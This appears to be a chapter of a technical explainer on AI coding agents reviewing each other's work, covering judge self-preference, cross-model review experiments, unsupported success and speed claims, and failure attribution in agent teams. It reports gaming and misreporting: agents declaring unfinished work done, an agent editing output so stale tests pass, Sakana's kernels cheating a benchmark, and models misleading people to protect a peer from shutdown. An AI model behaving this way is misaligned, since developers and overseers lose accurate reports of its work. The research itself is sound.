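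Combining versions still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for a single version to 131 for a majority vote of three. But a vote works by comparing programs' outputs, which a reviewer reading only one program can't do.

### Whether models favour their own work

Self-preference is when a judge rates its own work more highly than the work deserves. It is hard to tell apart from good judgement, because a strong model's work may deserve its high score. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares the judge's scores with separate reference judgements. For code, test results can serve as the reference. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) subtracts the test result (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail) from the judge's verdict (also 1 or 0) and averages the differences to measure bias. If a judge accepts 90 of its own 100 programs but only 70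 of the 100 pass the tests, its bias is +0.20. If its bias is the same for other models' programs, it is lenient but doesn't favour itself.

Much of the self-preference found in earlier studies may have been uncertainty about hard questions. A model that gets a hard question wrong also tends to misjudge other models' answers to it, so it can seem to favour its own mistakes. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) repeated four well-known experiments and compared the results with judgements of answers that the judge had not written. On average, uncertainty explained 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and half of the results lost statistical significance.

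Even without favouritism, a reviewer can pass a mistake because it would have made the same one. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that harmful self-preference persists on tasks where the judge fails, though using larger models and having the judge reason before its verdict reduce it. Goel and colleagues found that judges also give higher scores to other models that resemble them. The correlation between similarity and score averaged 0.84, and ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across judges after controlling for the judged model's accuracy. One Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a more accurate Llama model as 67% correct. These correlations don't prove that similarity caused the higher scores.

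A reviewer's capability also affects its judgements. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking other models, and each judge overrated models weaker than itself and underrated stronger ones. It accepted wrong answers that matched its own and rejected right answers to questions it had got wrong. A weak code reviewer could likewise reject a correct solution that it would not have found.

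The best support for using another family comes from Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, who tested 37 open models on logic, mathematics and general knowledge. They measured a reviewer's value as

gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct

Review increased the percentage of correct work most when the author and reviewer came from different model families, and least when a model checked its own work. Reviewers accepted more wrong answers when their own answers were more similar to the author's. Stronger models gained less from checking their own work but were better at checking work from other families. The tasks included no programming, and the largest model, with 72 billion parameters, was far from the strongest available.

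A reviewer's verdict can also be wrong for reasons other than shared mistakes. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* found that models sometimes mislead people to protect another model, so a reviewer may misreport a peer's performance when a low score would get that peer shut down.

### Claude and GPT-5.5 review each other

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 as reviewers of each other's code. Both models received the same 116 medium and hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming-contest problems with hidden tests.

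1. The author received the problem and wrote a Python program.
2. In four of the six conditions, a reviewer received the problem and the draft. It returned a final program, either the draft as it stood or a new version. It could not run any code.
3. The hidden tests judged the final program.

| Author | Reviewer | Problems solved | Drafts repaired | Drafts broken | Cost per problem | Time per problem |
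| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Claude | None | 91.4% | – | – | $0.23 | 86.2 s |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 3 | 3 | $0.39 | 135.8 s |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 82.8% | 3 | 13 | $0.38 | 118.0 s |
| GPT-5.5 | None | 71.6% | – | – | $0.19 | 38.5 s |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 89.7% | 26 | 5 | $0.44 | 112.4 s |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 84.5% | 21 | 6 | $0.31 | 67.9 s |

No pair of models solved more problems than Claude alone, and every pair cost more. When Claude reviewed GPT-5.5's drafts, the pair came within two problems of Claude's score alone but cost almost twice as much. A developer who could use either model would have done best to use Claude without a reviewer.

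A developer who had to use GPT-5.5 as the author would have benefited from either reviewer. Both gains were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The loss when GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude was also significant, but only just (adjusted *p* = 0.046). The two cross-model orders solved 104 and 96 problems, a difference that was not significant (adjusted *p* = 0.14). The experiment is therefore good evidence that review helps GPT-5.5's drafts, but much weaker evidence that it matters which of the two models writes and which reviews.

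The results fit the view that capability matters most, but they can't separate capability from model family. Each family had only one model, and the GPT model was the weaker author, so there was no equally strong reviewer from another family. When GPT-5.5 reviewed its own drafts, it produced a net gain of 15 problems, compared with 21 when Claude reviewed them, so most of the improvement needed only a second review, not a stronger or unrelated model. At least one of Claude's 26 repairs only removed formatting marks that had stopped the test program from reading the code, so part of the gap between the two authors may not reflect programming ability.

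Claude gained nothing from reviewing itself. It had spent more than twice as long as GPT-5.5 on its first drafts, and Xiang and colleagues suspect that it had already caught most of what a careful reading could find. Lu and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why Qwen3 and DeepSeek gained little from a separate self-review. Phrases such as "let me check" already appeared in 96% of Qwen3's original answers and 73% of DeepSeek's.

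Contest problems fit in one file and come with a complete statement of what the program should do. Suzhen Zhong, who researches code review by agents, cautions in LeadDev that the intentions and review habits of real projects are hard to reproduce in a single benchmark. A model's score for writing code is also an imperfect guide to how well it reviews code. In the BOBA experiment, the newer GPT-6 Astra accepted wrong and correct code about equally often.

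### Why permission to rewrite can do harm

When most drafts are correct, a reviewer that replaces them has few errors to fix and many correct answers it could break. Of Claude's 116 drafts, 106 were correct and 10 were wrong. GPT-5.5 fixed 3 of the wrong drafts and broke 13 of the correct ones. Even if it had fixed all 10, breaking those 13 would have left fewer problems solved than Claude solved alone.

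The change in the share of problems solved is

(1 − *p*) × *r* − *p* × *b*

where *p* is the share of drafts that are correct, *r* is the share of wrong drafts that the reviewer repairs, and *b* is the share of correct drafts that it breaks. For Claude's drafts, *p* was 0.914. A reviewer that repairs 30% of the wrong ones must break fewer than 2.8% of the correct ones to do any good, and GPT-5.5 broke about 12%. For GPT-5.5's own drafts, *p* was 0.716 and it repaired 64% of the wrong ones, so it could have broken up to 25% of the correct ones without a net loss. It broke 7%. The better the author, the more careful a reviewer with this power has to be.

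The instructions probably made the problem worse. They asked the reviewer to look for bugs and inefficiencies and then output a whole program, with no separate step for deciding whether the draft needed any change. In one case GPT-5.5 replaced a working method for calculating a running median with one that used a different data structure, and the new version failed. From reading such cases, Xiang and colleagues got the impression that GPT-5.5 tended to start over when it was unsure, while Claude kept the draft's structure and repaired a detail, but they didn't count how often this happened.

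A reviewer that can only comment does less damage. According to GitHub's *About the rubber duck agent*, Rubber Duck reports its concerns without changing files, and the main agent then takes the critique into account. If GPT-5.5 had worked this way, its 13 breakages would have started as mistaken comments that Claude could have rejected. Claude might also have rejected some correct comments, especially where it had misread the problem and did not reread it. That risk is probably worth taking when the reviewer is weaker than the author, because most of the author's drafts are already correct.

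### What a reviewer from another family adds

Testing whether a reviewer from a different model family helps requires comparing its review with a second review by the same model. Song (2026) made this comparison in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, using 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6 with 150 planted errors. Ten were code, and the rest were tutorials and presentation scripts.

One Claude review in a fresh session found 56 of the 150 planted errors. Adding a second Claude review raised the total to 64 (42.7%), while adding a GPT-5.4 review instead raised it to 85 (56.7%). Claude and GPT-5.4 still both missed 65 errors, compared with about 54 if each had missed as many errors but independently of the other.

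GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. Two GPT-5.4 reviews did almost as well as the mixed pair, with no significant difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap model from a third family, scored lower than a fresh Claude session on a measure that combines errors found with false alarms. On the ten pieces of code, Claude scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4 on that measure (40.7% to 37.2%) because it raised fewer false alarms.

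A reviewer from a different model family can also make its own mistakes. About 9% of the false alarms from the GPT and Gemini reviewers seemed to come from gaps in their knowledge. Most often in these cases, the reviewer claimed that a tool or feature in Claude's work did not exist.

Song's figures are rough. The work was in Korean, but many of Claude's reviews were in English, and the program that matched findings to planted errors relied partly on shared words. The program may therefore have missed some of Claude's correct findings and exaggerated the benefit of the mixed pair. The 56.7% is also the highest result from any combination of runs. Mixed pairs ranged from 44.7% to 56.7%, and pairs of Claude reviews ranged from 30.0% to 42.7%.

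GitHub ran its own test on code, but did not compare the results with those of a reviewer from the same model family. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with GPT-5.4 as its reviewer closed 74.7% of the gap between Sonnet alone and the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of difficult problems from real projects. On problems that span three or more files and normally take at least 70 steps, the pair scored 3.8% higher than Sonnet alone. A second Sonnet as the reviewer might have produced some of this gain, and Opus might have produced more.

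The same comparison is missing from paddo's log of 51 second reviews, which he ran with Codex, Grok or Gemini. Of these reviews, 29 found a serious bug and another 16 found a lesser one that Claude confirmed against the code. Claude discarded about a quarter of the second models' findings as wrong. Tests did not settle which findings were real, so Claude may have confirmed some false findings or discarded some real ones.

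The log doesn't include a second Claude review of the same changes, so it isn't clear that the other model's family made the difference. Another Claude session might have found many of the same bugs, as later rounds did during the Claude Code team's night of repeated reviews. But some of Claude's failures do repeat. In paddo's replay, Gemini 4 Argon always passed the two tests that Claude Opus kept failing, although no company's model succeeded on another change.

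He could add the missing control by randomly assigning each change, after its first Claude review, to a second review by either a fresh Claude session or a model from another family. Both would need the same instructions and a similar budget, and whoever checked the findings should not know which model produced them.

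## Overconfident verdicts and unsupported performance claims

Agents make many claims that no test has confirmed or refuted, like the findings in paddo's log. A model can write "all tests pass" or "28% faster" without any support, so a developer needs to know what evidence each kind of claim requires.

| Claim | Example from Link Shelf | Evidence that would support it |
| :- | :- | :- |
| The work is finished | "Search is done" | Tests that the author did not write pass, both for the new request and for what worked before |
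| A fault exists | "Search breaks on apostrophes" | An input that anyone can repeat, and the requirement that the result violates |
| One version is better | "The new import is 28% faster" | Repeated runs of both versions on the same inputs, with correct output and a difference larger than the usual variation |
| The agent is sure | "I am 95% confident" | A record of how often its past verdicts at that confidence were right |

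A claim that one agent is better than another also needs results from many different tasks, because repeated runs of a single task only show which agent does better on that task.

### "The work is finished"

Agents often say they have finished a task whether or not they have. TheBotCompany's agents claimed success on all four of their projects, including one whose target they had changed. Cuadron and Gupta measured how often such claims are wrong and what happens to the work that follows. Their BOBA benchmark contains 280 chains, each a series of 20 requests drawn from the history of a real Python project.

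1. The agent receives one request in a fresh conversation, along with the project as the previous request left it.
2. It changes the code, runs any tests it likes and submits when it believes the request is done.
3. A separate program runs the hidden tests for this request and the earlier ones. The agent never learns the result.
4. The next request arrives, whether or not the last one succeeded.

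A chain is complete if the project passes every hidden test after request 20. Ten models each attempted every chain eight times and completed 51% on average, ranging from 39% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 67% for Claude Opus 5.5. In fewer than 40% of attempts, an agent got through all 20 requests without failing one or breaking something along the way.

A silent miss is work that an agent submits as finished although it fails the hidden tests. Silent misses are uncommon at any single request, but the risk adds up over many requests. If an agent that has made no mistakes so far has a probability *h* of making one at the next request, its chance of completing 20 requests without a mistake is (1 − *h*)²⁰. Across the models, *h* was between about 3% and 6%, which gives chances between 29% and 54%. The observed rates ranged from 28% to 56%.

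The agents ran a test program before 97% of submissions, but submissions that followed a passing run failed the hidden tests almost as often as submissions overall (8.3% compared with 8.6%). An agent that has misunderstood a request will usually write tests that contain the same misunderstanding. An agent may also have no test for what it breaks. In 44% of the chains' first failures, the agent broke something that had worked before.

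This happened in cleo, a Python library for building command-line programs. Request 8 asked for three decorators, which are labels that a programmer places above a function to change how the library treats it. Each decorator had to register the function as a command, even when used alone. GPT-5.6 built this correctly. Request 9 went to a fresh instance and asked for a way to combine the three on one function. The new instance saw that the decorators were recent, concluded that there was "no earlier decorator contract to preserve", and rewrote two of them so that they no longer registered a function when used alone. It reported that all 41 application tests passed and submitted the work. The hidden test for request 9 passed, but two tests for request 8 broke and kept failing for the rest of the chain.

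Agents made new mistakes in 6.6% of requests when the project had no earlier failure and in 15.8% when it had at least one. Some of this difference arises because difficult requests tend to come together. To separate this from the effect of earlier failures, Cuadron and Gupta had three models attempt the same requests starting from the developers' own correct code.

| Model | Failed on correct code | Failed after a silent miss |
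| :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Fable 5 | 13.1% | 21.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 13.5% | 28.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 5.6% | 25.0% |

For GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3, this is good evidence that the broken code itself caused failures. The difference for Fable 5 could be due to chance. Agents also rarely repaired old mistakes without being told about them. Only 27% of tests that failed at some point in a chain ever passed again.

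### Two success rates for single requests

The abstract of the BOBA paper gives a 95% success rate for requests taken one at a time, while the body gives 66% to 84% for individual requests. The lower figures are for requests within chains, which are scored more strictly. If a test from an earlier request was already failing, the agent must make it pass too, without knowing the test exists. One earlier mistake can therefore make several later requests count as incomplete.

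| Result of a request inside a chain | Share of requests |
| :- | :- |
| Every test passed | 73.0% |
| Nothing new failed, but an earlier failure remained | 18.3% |
| Something new failed | 8.6% |

Agents therefore caused no new failure in about 91% of requests. When they started from the developers' correct code, they succeeded in 93% to 97%, depending on the model. Cuadron and Gupta don't identify the measurement behind the 95%, but these rates are close to it. The figures for correct code are a better guide for a developer who checks each change before requesting the next, while the 51% is more useful to one who plans to leave an agent alone for 20 requests.

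### One message from outside

Cuadron and Gupta then ran the chains again with minimal outside checking. If any of the chain's hidden tests failed after one of the first 19 requests, a fresh instance received that request again, with a message that external verification had failed. It had one attempt to fix the problem before the next request arrived.

Average completion rose from 51% to 59%. The gain ranged from 1 point for GPT-5.6 to 22 points for GLM-5.3, and for three of the ten models it was too small to distinguish from chance. The repairs also raised the average share of chains in which an agent broke a working test at some point, from about 35% to 41%. Each fresh instance had to work out what the code did before changing it.

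In a follow-up, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 repaired more of their failures when the message named the failing tests. Claude Opus 5.5's repair rate rose from 16.8% with the bare message to 44.5%, and GPT-6.1's rose from 12.6% to 37.1%. Both models also broke other tests more often when they had the names, apparently because they changed more code.

These messages came from a checker with access to the hidden tests, so it almost never missed a failure that those tests covered. Given the error rates of BOBA's reviewers, a reviewing agent would probably help less.

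### "There is a fault here"

A false alarm can do harm because agents tend to act on it. Cuadron and Gupta sent GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra the same failure message about work that had passed. Across more than 4,400 false alarms, the agents resubmitted their code unchanged only about 1% of the time. Nearly all the changes were harmless, but about 1.5% of the false alarms ended with broken code. These agents still had the conversation in which they had done the work. Fresh instances that received false alarms broke a passing test in 3.5% to 11.4% of cases, depending on the model and how frequent the alarms were.

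An author changing its code after a review therefore does not show that the reviewer was right. However, the agents had good reason to believe this message because it claimed to come from external verification. They might have defended their work more often if the comment had come from another agent.

A failing test is evidence of a fault only if the test matches the current requirements. Claude Fable 5 relied on outdated tests while working on lkml, another Python library. Earlier requests had asked for output with a name followed by a space and an opening brace, but two of the project's old tests still expected a colon after the name. A later instance, asked to add an unrelated function, ran the tests and saw these two fail. It recognised that the failures were outside its task but added the colon to the output anyway, "so all tests pass", and reported 87 passing tests. The output had been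 correct before the change, which broke two hidden tests.

### "I am sure"

A reviewer's stated confidence is useful only if it corresponds to how often the reviewer is right. This property is called calibration. A reviewer is well calibrated if, for every level of confidence *c*,

share of verdicts that are correct, among those given with confidence *c* = *c*

Suppose a reviewer gives 100 verdicts with 90% confidence, of which 62 are right, and 100 with 60% confidence, of which 58 are right. It is overconfident by 28 percentage points on the first group and 2 on the second. The average gap, weighted by the number of verdicts, is 15 points. Its 90% verdicts are also barely more reliable than its 60% verdicts, so a developer would gain little by checking only the less confident ones.

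Good calibration alone doesn't make a reviewer useful. A reviewer that is right 53% of the time and gives every verdict with 53% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its verdicts are only slightly more accurate than a coin toss. A useful reviewer also has to be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong.

BOBA's published rates imply that eight of its ten reviewers abstained in fewer than 1% of reviews, although most did hardly better than chance. This suggests overconfidence but doesn't measure it, since the reviewers didn't state their confidence as a percentage and may have chosen the likelier answer while still being unsure. The three GPT reviewers were also more lenient with their own mistakes. Without being told who had written the code, they accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong implementations and 37% to 52% of other models'.

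The coding agents' closing messages are a more direct measure of expressed confidence, and a claim of success in them was almost no evidence that the work was correct. Cuadron and Gupta sampled 300 silent misses and 300 correct submissions from an earlier run with five models. The agents had claimed success in 79% of the misses and 70% of the correct submissions. If 8.6% of all submissions were wrong, a submission would have a 9.7% chance of being wrong when the agent claimed success and a 6.0% chance when it did not. Most of that difference came from Fable 5, and there was no clear difference among the other four models.

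Some agents had evidence that they were wrong. In at least 43 of the 300 misses, a test that later failed in the hidden check was also failing when it last appeared in the agent's own test output. The agents may have dismissed these failures as old or unrelated problems, as Fable 5 at first did in lkml.

### How a guess becomes a fact

An orchestrator can make a worker's claim sound more certain than the worker did. Suppose the Link Shelf backend worker adds an index, a structure that helps a database find records.

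1. The worker reports: "The index should make search faster. I have not timed it."
2. The orchestrator has several reports to condense and writes: "Index added, search faster."
3. It asks the tester to confirm that "the faster search" returns the right bookmarks. The tester checks the bookmarks and reports that the faster search works.
4. The orchestrator opens a pull request with the description "Speeds up search (tested)".

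Each statement is close to the one before it, but nobody has measured the speed. The summary left out "should" and the fact that the worker had not timed anything. The tester's report then looked like a second source for the claim, although the tester had only repeated a phrase from its brief. A reviewer reading the description cannot tell that the claim began as a guess.

A summary always omits something, but an orchestrator can still use one word to record whether a worker measured, inferred or assumed a result. Cuadron and Gupta recommend sending the verdict of an outside check directly to the subagents, not only to the agent that delegated the work.

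### Working through a speed claim

A worker that takes measurements can still draw the wrong conclusion from them. Suppose it times five imports of a large bookmark file with the old code and five with the new.

| Version | Times in seconds | Mean | Median |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Old | 8.2, 9.9, 7.6, 8.8, 8.0 | 8.5 | 8.2 |
| New | 7.1, 9.4, 8.6, 8.0, 8.9 | 8.4 | 8.6 |

The worker compares the slowest old run with the fastest new one and reports that the new version is "28% faster", since (9.9 − 7.1) / 9.9 = 0.28. Comparing the fastest old run with the slowest new one would have shown the new version to be 24% slower. The means differ by 0.1 seconds, or about 1%, and the old version has the lower median. Across all 25 pairings of an old run with a new one, the new run is faster in 12, slower in 12 and equal in one.

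The times within each version vary by much more than 0.1 seconds, with a standard deviation of about 0.9 seconds. If the runs are independent and the times roughly follow a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval for the change extends from 1.2 seconds slower to 1.4 seconds faster. The data are therefore compatible with a useful improvement, no change or a noticeable loss. An 80% chance of detecting a true saving of 0.1 seconds would require roughly 1,200 runs of each version.

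An agent can produce the 28% figure without deliberately choosing misleading numbers. It might time the old code once, get 9.9 seconds, and then keep adjusting and timing the new code until a run looks good. Because it stops on a good run, the new code's time is selected from several attempts, while the old code's time comes from only one.

### Sakana's CUDA Engineer

Even careful timing is useless to a developer if the program doesn't do the work. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, which uses language models to write and optimise CUDA kernels, the small programs that carry out calculations on Nvidia's graphics processors. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 401*, quoted the company's claim of speed-ups "as high as 10—100x" over kernels in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. That range described the best results, while Sakana's median speed-up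 was 1.52 times across the 186 of 250 tasks that the system optimised successfully.

Some of the kernels were bogus because the system had found a way to cheat the evaluation. Clark credits the discovery to a Twitter user who had looked through the published kernels. In a statement reproduced in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, Sakana acknowledged the problem and added that its system could also find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. The company said it had strengthened its evaluation to close many of the loopholes, promised to revise the paper and its results, and apologised to readers for the oversight.

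Sakana had used KernelBench, a set of kernel-writing tasks. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists common ways generated kernels pass that benchmark's checks without doing the task. Some call PyTorch's existing functions instead of calculating anything themselves. Others include a new kernel but never use it. Because computers reuse memory, the correct answer may also still be in the memory that the checker will read, so a kernel that does nothing can appear to produce the right output almost instantly.

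Timing alone can't detect this because the program really does finish quickly, but comparing the time with a physical limit sometimes can. For example, a processor that reads 2,000 gigabytes per second needs at least 4 milliseconds to read 8 gigabytes. If a kernel that has to read all of that data appears to finish in 0.1 milliseconds, something is wrong with the test. A very large speed-up is therefore a reason to check the measurement before reporting the speed-up.

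Keeping the fastest of many kernels favours those that skip the work, just as choosing by score alone would have favoured agent 114 in the Darwin Gödel Machine. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* treats this as a central failure of agents that repeatedly optimise code. Across thousands of runs, it compares gains in the score the agent sees with gains on a separate set of real tasks, which measure the performance the researchers want.

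### Cursor's browser

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, published a much less precise claim in January 2026. Its engineer Wilson Lin wrote in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that hundreds of agents had worked on "building a web browser from scratch", running for close to a week and writing more than a million lines of code. Planning agents created tasks, workers carried them out, and a judge agent decided after each cycle whether to continue. Cursor also tried an integrator agent for quality control but removed it because it created bottlenecks. Lin said new agents could still understand the code and make "meaningful progress".

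Two days later, the blog post *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026) reported that an attempt to build the browser stopped with 34 compilation errors and that none of the last 100 commits compiled cleanly. Several of the project's own automated checks had also failed, so the problem was probably not limited to one person's computer. Lin's post included a screenshot and a link to the code, but no reproducible demonstration and no version known to work.

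embedding-shapes also noted that Cursor had never explicitly claimed that the browser worked. The post gave that impression by presenting the amount of code and the difficulty of the task alongside the screenshot. A million lines of code is evidence that the agents were busy, but a program with a million lines can still fail to start. The blogger proposed a modest minimum for anyone who claims to have built a browser: it should compile and display a trivial web page.

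The code may have been close to that minimum. In the discussion that embedding-shape started on the forum Hacker News, a commenter pointed to someone who had got the browser to compile after two hours of fixing errors and bugs, though some pages reportedly took a minute to load. If this second-hand account is accurate, the agents had produced most of a working program and a person had finished it.

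The original post does not respond to the criticism. Lin did discuss the project with Willison (2026) in *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, a recorded conversation published nine days after the post. Willison had tried the browser by then, so a usable version existed. His trial doesn't show whether one existed when Cursor made its claim, or how much of the repair work humans had done.

The same post contains a speed claim with even less support. Lin reported that an agent had made video rendering in an upcoming product "25x faster" by rewriting it in Rust. He didn't give the rendering times, test videos, number of runs or computer used, so readers can't tell whether the speedup was typical or the best case. The claim may well be true, since a rewrite can remove a serious inefficiency, and Cursor had merged the code. Lin was more cautious about a third project, in which agents spent over three weeks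 moving Cursor's own code from one interface framework to another. He reported that the change passed the company's automated tests and early checks but still needed careful review.

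## When poor results justify replacing an agent

A blogger who tried Cursor's browser could not compile it, but that alone did not justify replacing any one of the hundreds of agents that wrote it. Getting from "this work is bad" to "this agent should be replaced" requires five premises, and each can be false even if the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | How it could be false on Link Shelf |
| :- | :- |
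| The work is bad | The request said only "add search". The worker matched whole words, but the developer had wanted partial matches. |
| This agent caused it | The frontend worker's search box stays empty because the backend worker told it the wrong format for the results. |
| It would do so again | The worker published private bookmarks because its brief didn't mention them. With one more line in the brief, it gets them right. |
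| The alternative would do better | The test tool reports failures as passes, so any worker that relies on it will submit broken code. |
| The gain exceeds the cost of changing | Only two small changes remain, and trying out a new worker would take longer than repairing both by hand. |

Doubts about the premises compound. A manager that is 80% sure of each of the first four premises, assuming the earlier ones are true, should be only 41% sure that all four are true (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). Whether 41% is enough depends on the downsides of the change.

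### The work is bad

A rejection is weak evidence against a worker when the reviewer also rejects much correct code, as BOBA's three strict reviewers did. A vague request can also make a second worker look more skilled than the first. If "add search" has two reasonable readings, the second worker may happen to pick the one the developer had in mind, although a clearer request would have served both equally well.

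### This agent caused it

Failure attribution means finding which agent, and which of its steps, made a run fail. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the culprit with a thought experiment. Take a failed run and correct one mistake that agent *i* made at step *t*. Everything before the mistake stays the same, and the later steps follow from the correction. Then

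decisive(*i*, *t*) = 1 if the original run fails and the corrected run succeeds, and 0 otherwise

If a run contains several decisive mistakes, the agent that made the earliest one counts as responsible.

The Who&When dataset contains 184 failed runs, 126 from teams that a program assembled for a particular task and 58 from Magentic-One, a team of five agents that people designed. The tasks were general questions that called for web searches, files and some code, not software projects. Three experts spent 84 hours reading the logs to identify the agent responsible for each failure. Each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their own answers, which the three then settled by discussion.

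GPT-4o did much worse than the experts. When it read the whole log at once, it named the right agent in 53.5% of runs on average but the right step in only 8.7%, below the 11.6% expected from random guessing. When it read one step at a time and stopped at the first apparent mistake, it named the right step in 14.2% of runs but the right agent in only 32.1%.

*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a method can identify the agent responsible for a failure but pick the wrong step, because an agent acts many times in a run. When given the whole log, GPT-4o picked the wrong step in at least five out of six of the runs where it named the right agent. A manager acting on such a result could replace the agent at fault but warn its successor about the wrong step.

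### Better attribution in 2026

Newer models are much better at finding the step that caused a failure. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5 on Who&When, first with the plain log and then with a map of it. One agent draws the map, linking two steps when the later one reused something from the earlier one that contributed to the failure. A second agent starts at a suspicious step and follows the links backwards. It moves the blame to an earlier step only if the log shows the error came from there.

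| Method, without the correct answer | Agent, generated teams | Step, generated teams | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, Magentic-One |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| GPT-4o, whole log | 51.1% | 13.5% | 53.4% | 3.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, whole log | 67.2% | 46.4% | 50.0% | 22.4% |
| Claude Opus 5, with map | 71.2% | 55.2% | 63.8% | 29.3% |

Finding the agent at fault has improved less. On Magentic-One's runs, Opus 5 with the plain log did no better than GPT-4o. On the generated teams, the map helped it identify the right agent in only five more of 125 runs. A manager that dismissed whichever agent the map-based method blamed would dismiss the wrong one in 29% of the generated teams' failures and 36% of Magentic-One's. Bakish and colleagues warn against treating the method's output as a definitive assignment of blame.

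Who&When's logs also leave out what each agent received and record only what it wrote. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, estimate that this makes at least 21% of Who&When's cases impossible to attribute reliably. In the Link Shelf example, a worker that published private bookmarks looks careless in such a log. If the log also included the worker's brief, an investigator could see that the parent agent never mentioned privacy.

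Their dataset, TraceElephant, therefore also records the inputs. It has 220 failures, 44 of them by the coding agent SWE-Agent on SWE-bench. With the full record and the correct answer, an investigating agent identified the agent responsible in 65.9% of cases and the faulty step in 30.3%. Without the inputs and the description of the system, those figures fell to 54% and 17%. Letting the investigating agent re-run the system from suspicious points raised step accuracy to 33.3% but barely changed agent accuracy.

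On SWE-Agent's failures alone, the investigator identified the faulty component, such as planning or editing, 63.6% of the time, with or without re-running. Because SWE-Agent is a single agent, even this evidence is more about repairing an agent than choosing which member of a team to replace.

### The culprit depends on the definition

Suppose the backend worker writes a search that breaks on apostrophes, and the reviewer passes it. The worker is responsible under the definition used for Who&When, because correcting its mistake would have made the run succeed and there was no earlier mistake. But the reviewer is responsible under TraceElephant's definition, because its job was to catch such errors and the run could still have succeeded until it passed the search.

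Both answers are reasonable, but they lead to different replacements. Human experts also disagree about cases like these. When TraceElephant's annotators first labelled the failures independently, their agreement was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Researchers can avoid such disputes by causing the failure deliberately. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a collection of 12,326 failed runs. Its makers took successful runs, inserted one error into each, and kept those that then failed. The cause of each failure is therefore known, but real failures often have several causes. Even in this collection, some runs have more than one acceptable answer, according to *DeFA* (2026). Teams of agents remain the difficult case, and *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the single-agent runs because existing methods already get nearly all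 of them right.

Sometimes no agent is at fault for a failed run. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) collected 100 failed runs from a benchmark of tool use and excluded 12 because the agent's behaviour had not caused the failure. A method that attributes every failure to an agent would have been wrong about those 12.

### Failures of the team

Other failures come from how a team is organised. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri and Pan (2025) identified 14 kinds of failure by closely reading 150 runs, then used them to label more than 1,600 runs from seven systems with help from a language model.

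| Category | Share of failures | Example from Link Shelf |
| :- | :- | :- |
| System design | 44.2% | Nobody tells the workers when the task counts as finished |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | The frontend worker ignores the backend worker's message about the format |
| Verification | 23.5% | The tester checks that the page loads but never runs a search |

These categories describe what went wrong, and a different model might have done better with the same poor design. But Cemri and Pan also tried repairing the design while keeping the model, and two such repairs raised success rates by 9.4 and 15.6 percentage points. Replacing the agents would not have fixed those faults in the design.

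Discussion between agents can also turn a good answer into a bad one. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,211 failed runs in which agents worked in several rounds on coding and five other kinds of task. Failures to correct errors or to reach a sound joint decision were more common than isolated mistakes in the first round. Many problems appeared only after the agents had seen one another's answers. If a worker abandons a correct solution because three others disagree, improving how the team handles dissent would probably help more than replacing the worker.

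### It would do so again

Chance alone can produce a culprit. Suppose five agents each succeed on 70% of tasks, and each does ten. The probability that a particular agent scores five or fewer is

Σ C(10, *k*) × 0.7ᵏ × 0.3¹⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.15, adding the terms from *k* = 0 to *k* = 5

If their results are independent, the probability that at least one of the five does so badly is

1 − (1 − 0.15)⁵ ≈ 0.56

A manager that retires any agent with a score of five or less will therefore retire at least one agent more than half the time, even though all five agents are equally good. With 20 equally good agents, the probability is 96%. Equal ability is a realistic assumption because agents in a team often run on the same model with similar instructions.

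The replacement will then seem to have worked. If the new agent also succeeds on 70% of tasks, it has an 85% chance of completing more than five of its first ten, but the old agent would have had the same chance on its next ten.

More tasks make this mistake much rarer. If each of the five agents did 100 tasks, the chance of any of them scoring 50 or fewer would be about 0.01%. This assumes that the manager gives the agents tasks of similar difficulty. An agent that always gets the hardest ones can have a poor record however many tasks it does.

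Counting how often each agent is blamed over many runs has a similar weakness. These counts are more reliable than single attributions. All three methods that Zhang and colleagues tested correctly identified Magentic-One's web-browsing agent as the one that made the largest number of decisive mistakes. But any replacement would have to deal with the same unreliable websites. In TraceElephant, agents that browse, edit code or otherwise act on outside systems account for about half of the failures.

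A better test is to repeat the failed task from its original starting point, with one thing changed. If the Link Shelf worker exposes private bookmarks in eight of ten runs with the old brief and in none of ten with a corrected one, the brief needs replacing. If the worker fails just as often with the corrected brief, there is a much stronger reason to replace the worker.

### The alternative would do better

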